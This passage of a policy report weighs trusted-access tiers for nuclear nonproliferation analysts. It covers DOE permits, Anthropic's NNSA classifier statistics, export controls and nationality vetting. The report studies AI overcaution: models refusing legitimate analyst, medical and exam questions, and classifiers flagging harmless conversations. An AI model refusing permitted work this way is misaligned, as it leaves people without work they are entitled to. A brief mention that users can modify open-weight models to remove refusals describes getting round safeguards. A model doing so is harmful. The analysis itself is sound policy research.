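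| Uranium enrichment | The potential to take part in enrichment or to use centrifuges in its business, with no foreign control; or substantial services to a permit holder of this kind | Rarely |
| Secret data on plutonium production | Substantial work on a chemical processing plant or similar facility, or services to a permit holder doing such work | Rarely |
| Weapon design | Not available under these permits | No |

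A permit normally lasts two years, and the holder cannot transfer it. Even under a permit, each person needs a clearance from the department to see the data. The department can suspend or revoke a permit for false statements or broken rules, and a wilful violation can be a crime. The department may also open applications to public inspection, which the AI providers do not promise to do in their programmes.

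Part 725 would nevertheless serve outside analysts badly. They would probably want the enrichment category most, but the department reserves it for companies that could build enrichment plants or use centrifuges, and for those companies' advisers. A think tank that estimates Iran's output would not qualify, however good its reputation. The permits also give access to government files, whereas a trusted-access tier would mostly help analysts reason about public information.

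A public authority could still borrow the structure, which combines rising levels of proof, a fixed term and a separate check on each person. It would need new criteria for people who study nuclear programmes rather than build them.

The permits' future is slightly uncertain. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set Part 725 to expire in July 2031 unless the department extended it. The department withdrew that rule on 9 July after adverse comments, but a companion proposal with the same goal remains, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

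The US government has already arranged access to advanced models for its own scientists. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) reported in *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) that the Venado supercomputer moved to a classified network in early 2025 and was running OpenAI's reasoning models by August. Researchers at the three NNSA laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. Work on a classified network requires a clearance, so the government has vetted these users before they reach the models.

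The government chooses who at the laboratories can use OpenAI's models, but OpenAI keeps some control over what they use them for. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* commits the company to supporting the laboratories' nuclear security work, with "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its own cleared researchers. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) announced a further agreement with the department that leaves individual projects to later contracts. Neither announcement specifies which nuclear questions the laboratories' models will answer that public models will not.

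Anthropic divides authority in a similar way. Its usage policy lets it write contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities". A national nuclear inspectorate could use this clause to ask for looser limits on enrichment questions, and its legal mandate would be the main evidence. But Anthropic judges whether the contract's protections are adequate, so the state's authority supports the request but doesn't settle it. The clause covers only "certain governmental customers", which leaves out think tanks and universities. The IAEA is a borderline case because its members are governments but it is not one itself.

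Another strong argument for public authority is that companies lack some of the secrets they would need to recognise a dangerous answer. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* accepts that the sensitivity of weapons information makes nuclear risks hard for a private firm to assess alone. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs written at a classification level they could share. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar problem in protecting nuclear sites, where developers who lack realistic information about threats struggle to design tests or decide what counts as an unacceptable risk.

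Governments have gaps in their knowledge too. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable repeatedly said that policymakers often do not understand current models well enough to write precise rules, while developers often do not understand nuclear operations. They were mainly discussing military command systems, but an access programme would face the same problem. A government office might know exactly which facts are dangerous and still misjudge what a model can work out from harmless ones.

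Government control would also put pressure on analysts who are valuable because they are independent. In 2002 the US government cited purchases of aluminium tubes as evidence that Iraq was building centrifuges. David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security publicised experts' doubts, and after the invasion investigators concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. An analyst who needed the government's permission to use the best tools might hesitate to contradict it in public.

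Secrecy could make this pressure harder to see. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, discusses the US order of June 2026 against foreign users of Anthropic's models. It warns that decisions about who may use the most advanced models are quietly moving from open politics into national security. If a government turned down an analyst on classified grounds, the analyst would have little to appeal against.

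An international body could assess researchers without depending on any one government. It could apply the same criteria to a Brazilian analyst and a German one, and several providers could accept its decision. The IAEA is the obvious candidate, but its members include governments whose programmes its inspectors have investigated. Those governments would presumably want a say in who gets better tools for investigating them.

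No such body exists for AI. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable doubted that a model based on the IAEA would suit AI, because private companies lead AI research, whereas states developed nuclear technology and still control it closely. The report recommends gradual work on shared norms instead.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, which announces the start of the Asilomar Process, calls for a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts decide together which capabilities need limits. That doesn't settle who should have access to those capabilities, but the forum could also agree on access criteria for providers to apply. This arrangement would be easier to set up than an international office that issues permits.

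### One rule for everyone

Other people would apply the same nuclear restrictions to everyone who uses a provider's public models, whatever their profession. This rule need not cover government systems such as Venado, which the public cannot access. Its supporters could disagree about whether to loosen the restrictions or keep them strict.

The case for a loose rule starts from the difficulty of getting fissile material. Lackner and Kara think a group outside government might manage to build a crude device from public information if it could get past the guards, barriers and computer security around the material. The Frontier Model Forum adds that in nuclear security, unlike biology or chemistry, it is hard to identify knowledge that is harmful by itself. The Forum suggests that protecting facilities better may do more good than concentrating on what AI models can do.

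If this is right, a public model could answer most technical questions about enrichment and reprocessing while still refusing to help with weapon design or attacks on facilities. Analysts would not need to show a passport, find a sponsor or tell a company what they were working on. A student in Lagos would get the same answer as a retired inspector in Vienna. A loose rule would also spare providers from deciding who counts as an analyst, which any tier would require.

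Models that anyone can download strengthen this case. Lackner and Kara warn that a malicious user can easily disable the restrictions on such models, and that some developers may never add adequate ones. A strict rule on commercial models would then mainly inconvenience people who obey it. How much it would inconvenience them depends on how much better the best commercial models are than the downloadable ones. If they are much better, the strict rule still denies a proliferator something useful.

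Neither source recommends a looser public rule. Lackner and Kara want developers to stop models from reconstructing non-public details of sensitive sites, and the Frontier Model Forum treats classifiers and the removal of some training data as possible defences. Both sources drew on workshops funded by the Forum, whose members are AI companies with an interest in the conclusion that most of the responsibility lies with others, though Lackner and Kara state that their conclusions are their own. Their argument about guarded material also applies poorly to governments.

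Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, criticizes nuclear restrictions on different grounds. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there are no secrets for a classifier to protect. She does not argue that analysts should get more help, but if she is right, providers could drop much of the filtering at little risk, and analysts would have less need for a trusted-access tier.

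Anthropic partly answered this in August 2025, when it published its general case for the classifier. Its concern is that the physics behind reactors also applies to weapons, and that more capable models may give users dangerous technical knowledge. It does not claim that Claude holds secrets. Anthropic took the question to the NNSA because the agency can compare a model's answers with what is actually secret. It also reports that the classifier caught deliberately concerning prompts from the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is evidence that the classifier can detect a worrying request, but not that Claude's answer would have helped anyone.

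Khlaaf's argument is strongest for facts that a model could only have learned from a secret document, and weaker for conclusions that it can reach by reasoning. Phillips had no secret documents, yet the government classified what he wrote. Lackner and Kara's experts worried most about models that combine large amounts of public information and fill in what officials have blacked out, although some doubted that the newest models add much here. The absence of secrets in the training data is therefore only partly reassuring, and less so as models get better at reasoning.

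The case for a strict rule is that any privileged channel becomes a target. If no analyst has special access, nobody can steal an analyst's account to get it, deceive a reviewer into granting it or recruit an insider who already has it. A list of approved analysts would show a hostile intelligence service whose passwords to steal. AI may also make such attacks easier. Lackner and Kara warn that models can write convincing, personalized messages to extract information from a nuclear facility's staff or recruit one of them. Nonproliferation institutes could receive the same kind of message, and many have little money for security.

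A strict rule also treats all nationalities alike, because it refuses everyone. It is easier to test, since a provider with several tiers has to check the restrictions in each one and make sure users cannot move between them. Under a strict rule, the provider also never has to explain why it turned down a particular analyst.

Its supporters have to accept that analysts will lose some useful help, and that a few privileged channels will exist anyway. Government laboratories have their own models, Anthropic can adapt its restrictions for government customers, and some of a provider's own staff need to test what its models can do. Refusing analysts would remove only one set of targets. It would also give government analysts a larger advantage over the outsiders who check their claims.

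The argument for a loose rule assumes that nuclear answers are harmless enough to give to everyone, while the argument for a strict rule assumes that they are worth stealing an analyst's account to get. Both are unlikely to be true of the same answers. A trusted-access tier makes sense only for help that is useful enough to a weapons programme to withhold from the public, but not so dangerous that a single leak would outweigh the good that analysts could do with it. Estimates of an enrichment plant's performance may fall in this range. Comparing satellite images probably doesn't, because the public can already do it.

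### Where the views part

Supporters of these views disagree on four questions. One is how much legitimate work the current restrictions block, and how much of it a trusted-access tier would allow. If analysts can already get most of the answers they need from public models, a single rule for all users hinders them little, and neither companies nor governments need to vet anybody.

People also disagree about whether anyone can fairly vet members of an international profession. Part 725 excludes foreign individuals, and a provider that admits them has to judge institutions and careers it may know little about. A single rule for all users would avoid these judgments, but it would treat an IAEA inspector the same as an anonymous user.

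The three views also differ on what happens when an approved user abuses the access or loses control of it. Supporters of provider vetting rely on monitoring and closing accounts. A government can also prosecute, at least within its own borders. Supporters of a strict rule expect both the provider and the government to act too late, since nobody can take back an answer that a weapons programme has already received.

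The last question is whether US companies should be allowed to act as gatekeepers for nonproliferation work, much of which is done outside the United States and some of which contradicts the US government. Provider vetting openly gives them that role, and a single rule would still give them much of it because they would write the rule.

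## How much legitimate work is blocked and what a tier would add

If public models already answer most of what nonproliferation analysts ask, there is little reason to build a trusted-access tier. The main published figures on nuclear restrictions come from Anthropic's test of the classifier it developed with the NNSA. The classifier flagged none of the harmless questions, but the test probably included only about eighty, and most were probably easier to classify than an analyst's questions.

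### How Anthropic and the NNSA built the classifier

NNSA staff began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024 to find ways people could use them to develop weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the pilot covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and would run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell how much nuclear help the model could have given without restrictions.

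After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators meant to separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a real-time classifier.

The NNSA and Anthropic then had to check that the classifier worked. The NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so Anthropic generated synthetic prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 prompts.

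In the test Anthropic reported, the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries, missed the other 5.2 per cent, and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. The misses matter less if the model contains no nuclear secrets, as Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues. Axios first reported the 5.2 per cent as harmless conversations wrongly flagged, and later corrected the story. Readers who saw only the first version could have concluded that the classifier stopped one legitimate user in twenty.

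### What zero false positives can show

Anthropic's description does not give the number of harmless prompts, but its percentages allow an estimate. Every error was a missed weapons query. The classifier missed 5.2 per cent of weapons queries, and these misses made up 3.8 per cent of all labels, so weapons queries were about 73 per cent of the test (3.8 ÷ 5.2) and harmless prompts about 27 per cent. Because Anthropic rounded its figures, the harmless share could be anywhere from 25 to 29 per cent. In a test of 300 prompts, roughly 80 would have been harmless.

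Eighty cases without an error are too few to rule out occasional errors. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless conversation with probability *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent confidence limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. For small *p*, this limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 80 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 3.75 per cent.

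The table applies the same rule to an invented million harmless nuclear conversations:

| Harmless test cases, all labelled correctly | Highest error rate still plausible | Wrong flags in an invented million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.75% | Up to 37,500 |
| 300 | 1% | Up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 1,000 |

The real number could also be close to zero, and a test of this size is too small to distinguish the two. The difference matters because people who want to build a nuclear weapon are rare. Suppose the same invented traffic also included 100 conversations about building one. The classifier would catch about 95 of them, but at the highest plausible error rate only about one flag in 400 would be correct. Even at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, only about one in twelve would be. A provider could not reasonably close accounts because of a flag alone.

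This calculation assumes that the test prompts resembled real conversations, so it probably overstates the classifier's accuracy. Anthropic describes the prompts as clear examples and found real traffic more complex. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier's true error rate is therefore above zero, but Anthropic did not say how high it is.

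A student may ask how enrichment works, while an analyst asks what a particular plant could produce if its operators ran it differently, which is closer to the line between allowed and blocked requests. The NNSA's indicators separate weapons development from energy, medicine and policy, but an estimate of another country's fissile material does not fit neatly into any of those categories.

Analysts also ask nuclear questions more often than students do. If each conversation independently carried the full 3.75 per cent risk of a wrong flag, a student who had three nuclear conversations would have an 11 per cent chance of at least one wrong flag, and an analyst who had a hundred would have a 98 per cent chance, even before allowing for harder questions.

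However, a flag does not necessarily mean a refusal. When Anthropic published its results in August 2025, the classifier was experimental and monitored a percentage of Claude's traffic. A flagged analyst might have received a full answer and never known about the review. It is not publicly clear whether the classifier now blocks answers.

The results are also more than a year old, and Anthropic's relations with the government have been difficult since. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, March 2026) reported that President Trump had told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with the company's technology. A classifier based on the NNSA's indicators would need the agency's help to keep up with more capable models.

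### Evidence that models refuse nuclear analysts

No nonproliferation analyst appears to have published an account of a refusal that held up real work, and nobody appears to have surveyed the profession. Analysts have had time to run into problems, since the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) mentioned Ian Stewart's experiments with language models for text and open-source analysis. The lack of complaints since then is weak evidence that refusals are tolerable, but some analysts may have switched models, and others may not want to disclose that an AI company flagged them.

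Tests for over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, seldom report nuclear questions separately. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. It pairs each of 1,235 harmful prompts with a harmless prompt that uses similar keywords. Of the harmful prompts, 389 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, but the main results do not separate nuclear prompts from the rest of that group. In the study, models refused harmless prompts up to about twice as often in Korean as in English. An analyst who works in Korean may therefore have more legitimate requests refused than a colleague who works in English.

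This benchmark's scoring also conflicts with some analysts' work. Lee and colleagues count revealing the coordinates of a secret facility among the most serious harms, but a satellite analyst may be trying to find such a facility. Training a model to do well on this measure could make it less useful for detecting undeclared sites.

More general tests do not much resemble an analyst's work. *SSP-Bench* (2026) includes harmless questions that use sensitive terms, but most of these questions are only 8 to 15 words long, and they avoid explanations such as "for my thesis". Analysts often work through a problem in long sessions, which may make a block more likely, and can explain why they are asking, which may make it less likely. The results are therefore a poor guide to analysts' experience.

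System cards, the safety reports that providers publish with new models, add little evidence of how much legitimate nuclear research is blocked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has sections on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, but none on nuclear ones. Its benchmarks for disallowed content measure how often the model avoids unsafe answers, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. In another system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but a low rate across many topics can hide a high rate in one of them.

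Fable 5 launched with a much larger safety margin than any earlier model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) then found that the model refused ordinary medical exam questions and routine descriptions of rare diseases at rates well above the average Anthropic had reported, which was under 5 per cent of sessions. The refused questions looked nothing like pathogen design, which Anthropic had given as an example of what its classifier targets. The researchers tested the model from outside, so they could not tell whether the classifier had caused the refusals.

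OpenAI made a similar choice in cybersecurity. Its restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and the company accepts that this can inconvenience legitimate users. These cases show that providers sometimes restrict a whole subject when they are worried about it, but not that any provider has done so with nuclear questions.

A modest test could measure how much legitimate work is blocked. *RefusalBench* (2026) gives 19 models prompts from biological research, including dual-use ones with a legitimate purpose. It also includes 15 prompts that every model should refuse, to check that a model with few refusals is not answering everything. A nuclear version could take its legitimate questions from analysts' published work. NNSA staff could write the questions that a model should refuse and keep them private.

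### What analysts would gain, task by task

Until someone runs such a test, any comparison of tasks is a judgement based on providers' published rules and how closely each task resembles weapons work.

| Kind of task | Do public models help now? | What would a tier add? | What would it risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and history | Yes, with few refusals likely | Almost nothing | Very little |
| Imagery and trade data | Mostly, though requests about secret sites or hard-to-get goods may fail | Some help, mainly with long investigations | Helping smugglers avoid detection or attackers choose targets |
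| Material estimates | With general explanations; detailed work on a plant is more likely to run into restrictions | Probably the most for outside analysts | Helping a state plan or improve its production |
| Verification methods | With general explanations; less reliably on how a state might cheat | A good deal for inspectors and the laboratories that support them | Showing a state which forms of concealment work |
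| Weapon design | No | Nothing, because it stays closed to everyone | Not applicable |

In policy work, unreliable answers are a bigger problem than refusals. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested eight leading models on expert-written scenarios covering nonproliferation, arms control and crises. The models often gave different answers to the same scenario on repeated runs, and their choices changed with the country whose decision-maker they were playing. Looser restrictions would not fix this. A historian or a treaty specialist would do better to ask the same question several times and check the sources.

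AI could help analysts of imagery and trade data a lot, but much of that help doesn't depend on a tier. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) describes models that could flag controlled goods, investigate buyers and search very large numbers of transaction records for anomalies. Models that turn images into text could help customs officers spot sensitive items. Public models have little reason to refuse most of these tasks, which involve sorting ordinary commercial data. A refusal is more likely when an analyst asks which innocent-looking purchases could together supply a secret plant.

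Several of the most promising tools are monitoring systems, not chatbots. Pan and Cheng mention a model, under development at two US national laboratories, that looks for anomalies in data from plants that separate plutonium, to alert IAEA inspectors to a possible diversion. The IAEA also sees potential in using AI to review footage from its surveillance cameras. A trusted-access tier might help staff write or check the software, but it could not replace the access to a facility's own data or the careful validation that these systems need.

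Pan and Cheng think such tools are scarce because companies earn too little from building them, even though the public benefits from better detection. They propose taxing AI developers according to how much their models add to the risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with credits for money or tools that help prevent the spread of these weapons. A provider could reasonably ask for credit for giving analysts fuller nuclear assistance. It should get more credit for funding tools that the IAEA can use, because looser restrictions cost the provider little and may help only a few people.

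Material estimates are probably the best reason to have a tier. A model could check an outside analyst's calculation of breakout time, identify the most important assumptions and compare them with earlier estimates. Analysts have long done this work without AI, so a refusal would mostly just slow down experienced analysts. But it could stop a junior analyst or a two-person organisation, because they may have nobody else to check the work.

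For verification methods, a model would be most useful if it could reason about how a state might cheat, because inspectors need to know a method's blind spots before they rely on it. A state that wants to hide a programme could use the same information, so a leak could do more harm here than in most other areas. The people with the strongest need work mainly at the IAEA, in governments and at national laboratories, where a provider could give access to the institution rather than to individuals.

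Most analysts would lose little if a trusted-access tier excluded weapon design. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) says that monitoring has long concentrated on fissile material because the final work on a weapon can take place in small laboratories and is difficult to observe. Some government specialists need to understand weapon design, but they can work with classified systems.

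A narrow tier for material estimates and verification methods, with some help for trade investigations, would cover most of what analysts are likely to be missing. A general nuclear tier would add little for most of them.

### The risk from technically advanced states

Allison and Herzog give reasons to think a commercial model could be useful even to governments that already have nuclear engineers. They estimate that roughly ten technologically advanced members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have complete knowledge of how to produce fissile material but have not built weapons. AI could help such a state work faster, use less experienced staff or better hide a weapons programme, even though the state does not need AI to learn the basics. Combined with new manufacturing methods, AI might also reduce the need for conspicuous factories.

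Allison and Herzog model this as a race between technologies that help a state build a weapon secretly and technologies that help others detect it. They give each side a score. Their Relative Advantage Index is the proliferators' score minus the detectors' score:

*Index = P − D*

The detectors start ahead, 50 to 20. The proliferators' score rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because commercial AI improves quickly until it reaches physical limits. The detectors' score rises in occasional steps, because governments and inspectorates have usually improved their methods after a crisis.

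The probability of detecting a secret programme depends on the gap:

*Probability of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × Index))*

A small lead greatly improves the chance of detection. Detectors have about a 98 per cent chance of finding a programme when they are ahead by 10 points, compared with about 12 per cent when they are behind by the same margin. Allison and Herzog assume a 5 per cent chance each year that some state starts a secret programme, and add up the expected number that go undetected over ten years. They also test a much larger and earlier investment in detection.

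| Time for the proliferators' technology to double | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | With the large investment in detection |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | Almost 0 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Allison and Herzog make clear that these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume a 5 per cent chance of an attempt each year and at least a 10 per cent chance of catching it, so the ten-year total cannot exceed 0.45. A result of 0.40 therefore means that detection has almost completely failed in the model. If they also assume that a large lead for the proliferators tempts more states to try, the worst case rises to 1.44, and the investment in detection reduces it to 0.90.

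A trusted-access tier could raise both scores. It would help the detectors if analysts used it well, and the proliferators if one of them got hold of an account or its answers. The model includes neither effect, so it cannot show whether a tier would do more good than harm. It does give a reason to act early, because Allison and Herzog find that while AI is improving fast, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling the upgrade's size does.

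Helping analysts also has limited value in the worst case. If the proliferators' technology doubles every seven months, better detection hardly changes the result unless the proliferators' lead also tempts more states to try. In that case, Allison and Herzog put more weight on export controls, limits on releasing model weights (the files needed to run a model) and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb. A provider that expected such rapid progress would be right to worry more about leaks than about refusals.

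Others doubt that AI will help proliferators so quickly. Allison and Herzog cite Montgomery's argument that states may struggle to adopt new technologies in their nuclear programmes, as they have in the past, but reply that general-purpose AI is different because many people already use it for other work. VCDNP's *Revolution or Evolution*, which draws on a one-year technical study, concludes that AI has not yet revolutionised the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It also distinguishes between being able to build such weapons and wanting to. How quickly AI could help probably varies by country. A state with good engineers and a secret programme under way could use a model's help much sooner than one that first had to build an industry.

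### What refused analysts do instead

An analyst who gets a refusal can explain the purpose and try again, or use a weaker model. OpenAI offers users of GPT-5.6 an easy way to retry a prompt on a less capable model. When Anthropic blocks a biology request, it passes the request to Claude Opus 5. If a nuclear block worked the same way, the analyst would lose only the difference in capability between the two models. That difference could matter a great deal for a long calculation with many uncertain assumptions, though it might not for a summary of inspection reports.

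Analysts can also go back to published papers, their own spreadsheets and colleagues with the right background. Large institutes can do this more easily than people who work alone. Some analysts will drop the question, and nobody will count the lost work because no report appears.

The other option is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released one that was powerful, cheap and easy to run locally, Pan and Cheng warned that no provider can detect misuse of such a model or enforce restrictions on it. The same feature is an advantage for an analyst with confidential material, because the questions stay on the analyst's own computers.

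Open-weight models have often refused fewer requests. In *Forbidden Science* (2025), a Mistral model running locally tried to answer every dual-use science question in the test, while Claude refused most of them. An analyst would still have to check whether the answers were right. Open-weight models as released also refuse some requests. When Lee and colleagues made plainly harmful requests without any tricks, the 14 models they tested, five of them open-source, complied with fewer than 10 per cent on average. Users can modify an open model to remove its refusals, but a small policy institute may lack the expertise to do so or the hardware to run a large model well.

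How much a tier would add depends on how far the best commercial models are ahead of downloadable ones on each task. The provider could allow a task for everyone if the gap is small. A large gap means that analysts would gain a lot from a tier, but so would a proliferator who broke into it. Providers could measure the gap by giving both kinds of model the same nuclear tasks, and would have to repeat the test as new models came out.

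Providers also have their own reason to keep analysts. When an analyst moves to a local model, the provider sees fewer of the difficult but legitimate questions it needs to improve its classifier. It would have to tune the classifier on invented prompts and questions from students and news readers, and would keep making mistakes with analysts.

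## Nationality and the vetting of an international profession

A tier for material estimates and verification methods would serve analysts in many countries. A provider can verify their identities, but their nationality is harder to deal with. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it, and governments distrust some nationalities more than others. In June 2026 the US government made nationality the criterion for using two AI models, and for two weeks almost nobody could use them.

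### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public with heavy restrictions, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On the afternoon of 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained the same day that this applied even to the company's own foreign employees.

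The government was concerned that people could get around Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity work. Anthropic disputed how serious this was but complied with the order. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", the company switched off both models for everyone, including US citizens.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets it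 require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither power fitted well. Section 744.22 covers a limited set of countries, but Commerce applied it to all foreigners, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Commerce had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had advised companies that letting someone use software over the internet without giving them the code was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that authority.

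Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that when a foreigner uses a model inside the United States, there is an export only if the provider "releases" technology to that person. Someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. Commerce could reply that a user who asks enough questions can train a rival model on the answers, a process known as distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, access to a model should not count as a release just because a user could laboriously copy the model.

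Commerce lifted the licence requirement in two steps. On 26 June it exempted a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included around 100 organisations, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

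In return, Anthropic had promised to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce kept the right to bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change, as Baran (2026) also reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

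No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked for the evidence behind the order and asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process in the 2018 Act (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

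In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models. A provider planning a nuclear tier therefore has to allow for another such letter, which could shut out all its foreign analysts in an afternoon.

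### What it takes to sort users by nationality

To apply the June order correctly, Anthropic would have needed proof of immigration status from a very large number of people, because passports alone would not have been enough to identify foreign persons. The export regulations define a "foreign person" as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a refugee or asylum holder with protected status. An Indian engineer with a green card travels on an Indian passport but counts as a US person. A driving licence, which Anthropic also accepts as proof of identity, usually does not establish citizenship.

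The provider would also have needed to know about people who had no account. Many businesses build a model into their own software, so an employee may use it without signing in to the provider's site. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for foreign staff and contractors who could reach the models indirectly, through sales platforms, coding tools or automated agents. Only employers know their workers' nationalities, and many had never had a reason to match them to the software each person used.

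The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by approving employers. Once an organisation was on the list, its Brazilian and Canadian staff could use Mythos 5 on the same terms as their American colleagues. This was much easier to administer and fairer to foreigners at the approved organisations, but it did nothing for people elsewhere. The first organisations Anthropic readmitted were all American, and the company was still negotiating over its international partners when the controls ended.

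A nuclear tier would have far fewer users than Fable 5 had among the general public. The provider could ask for citizenship and immigration status on the application form and refuse to let approved organisations build the model into other products. The June case is therefore good evidence that a provider cannot sort a mass market by nationality at short notice, but weaker evidence about a few thousand analysts who apply in advance. For these analysts, the difficulty is deciding how citizenship and immigration status should affect access.

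### The standing rules on foreign users

Commerce's ordinary rule on deemed exports is milder than the June order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country.

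The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, treat an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of Britain as British, even on a visit to Germany. When someone's status is unclear, the bureau looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties. An Indian researcher on sabbatical from an organisation on the US Entity List, which names foreign bodies subject to special export restrictions, counts as that organisation because the researcher still works for it. A former employee does not. Published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share, are exempt.

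Unlike Commerce's rules, the State Department's rules on arms technology consider every citizenship a person holds or has ever held, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. The Department of Energy, rather than Commerce, regulates technology for producing special nuclear material.

The Department of Energy's regulation, Part 810, would matter most to a nuclear tier. It is separate from the permits for Restricted Data and governs the help that people under US jurisdiction give to nuclear activities abroad. The department's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* lists enrichment, reprocessing, fuel fabrication and most reactor technology as within the regulation's scope. Disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country, wherever the conversation takes place. The department considers all of a person's citizenships and permanent residencies,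 so someone who is both French and Iranian is still treated as both after moving to Paris. It generally stops counting a citizenship that the person has formally renounced. Disclosures to green-card holders and refugees are exempt, as they are under Commerce's rule.

The department has authorised transfers of ordinary reactor technology to a list of countries in advance. Its FAQs give India as an example of a country not on the list, so absence from it is a poor guide to which states Washington regards as a proliferation risk. The list makes no difference for enrichment and reprocessing technology, because a company needs specific authorisation for every destination. A British analyst and an Indian one would therefore pose the same legal problem if they asked for controlled enrichment technology.

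Part 810 exempts public information and fundamental research, but the exemption may not cover an analyst who uses a model trained on public documents. The Department of Energy warns that "interpretation or analysis of publicly available information" may be controlled if the analysis itself is not public. A model's answer is often this kind of analysis, since it combines public facts in a new way and only one person sees it. The newest entries in the department's FAQs date from 2019 and do not discuss AI.

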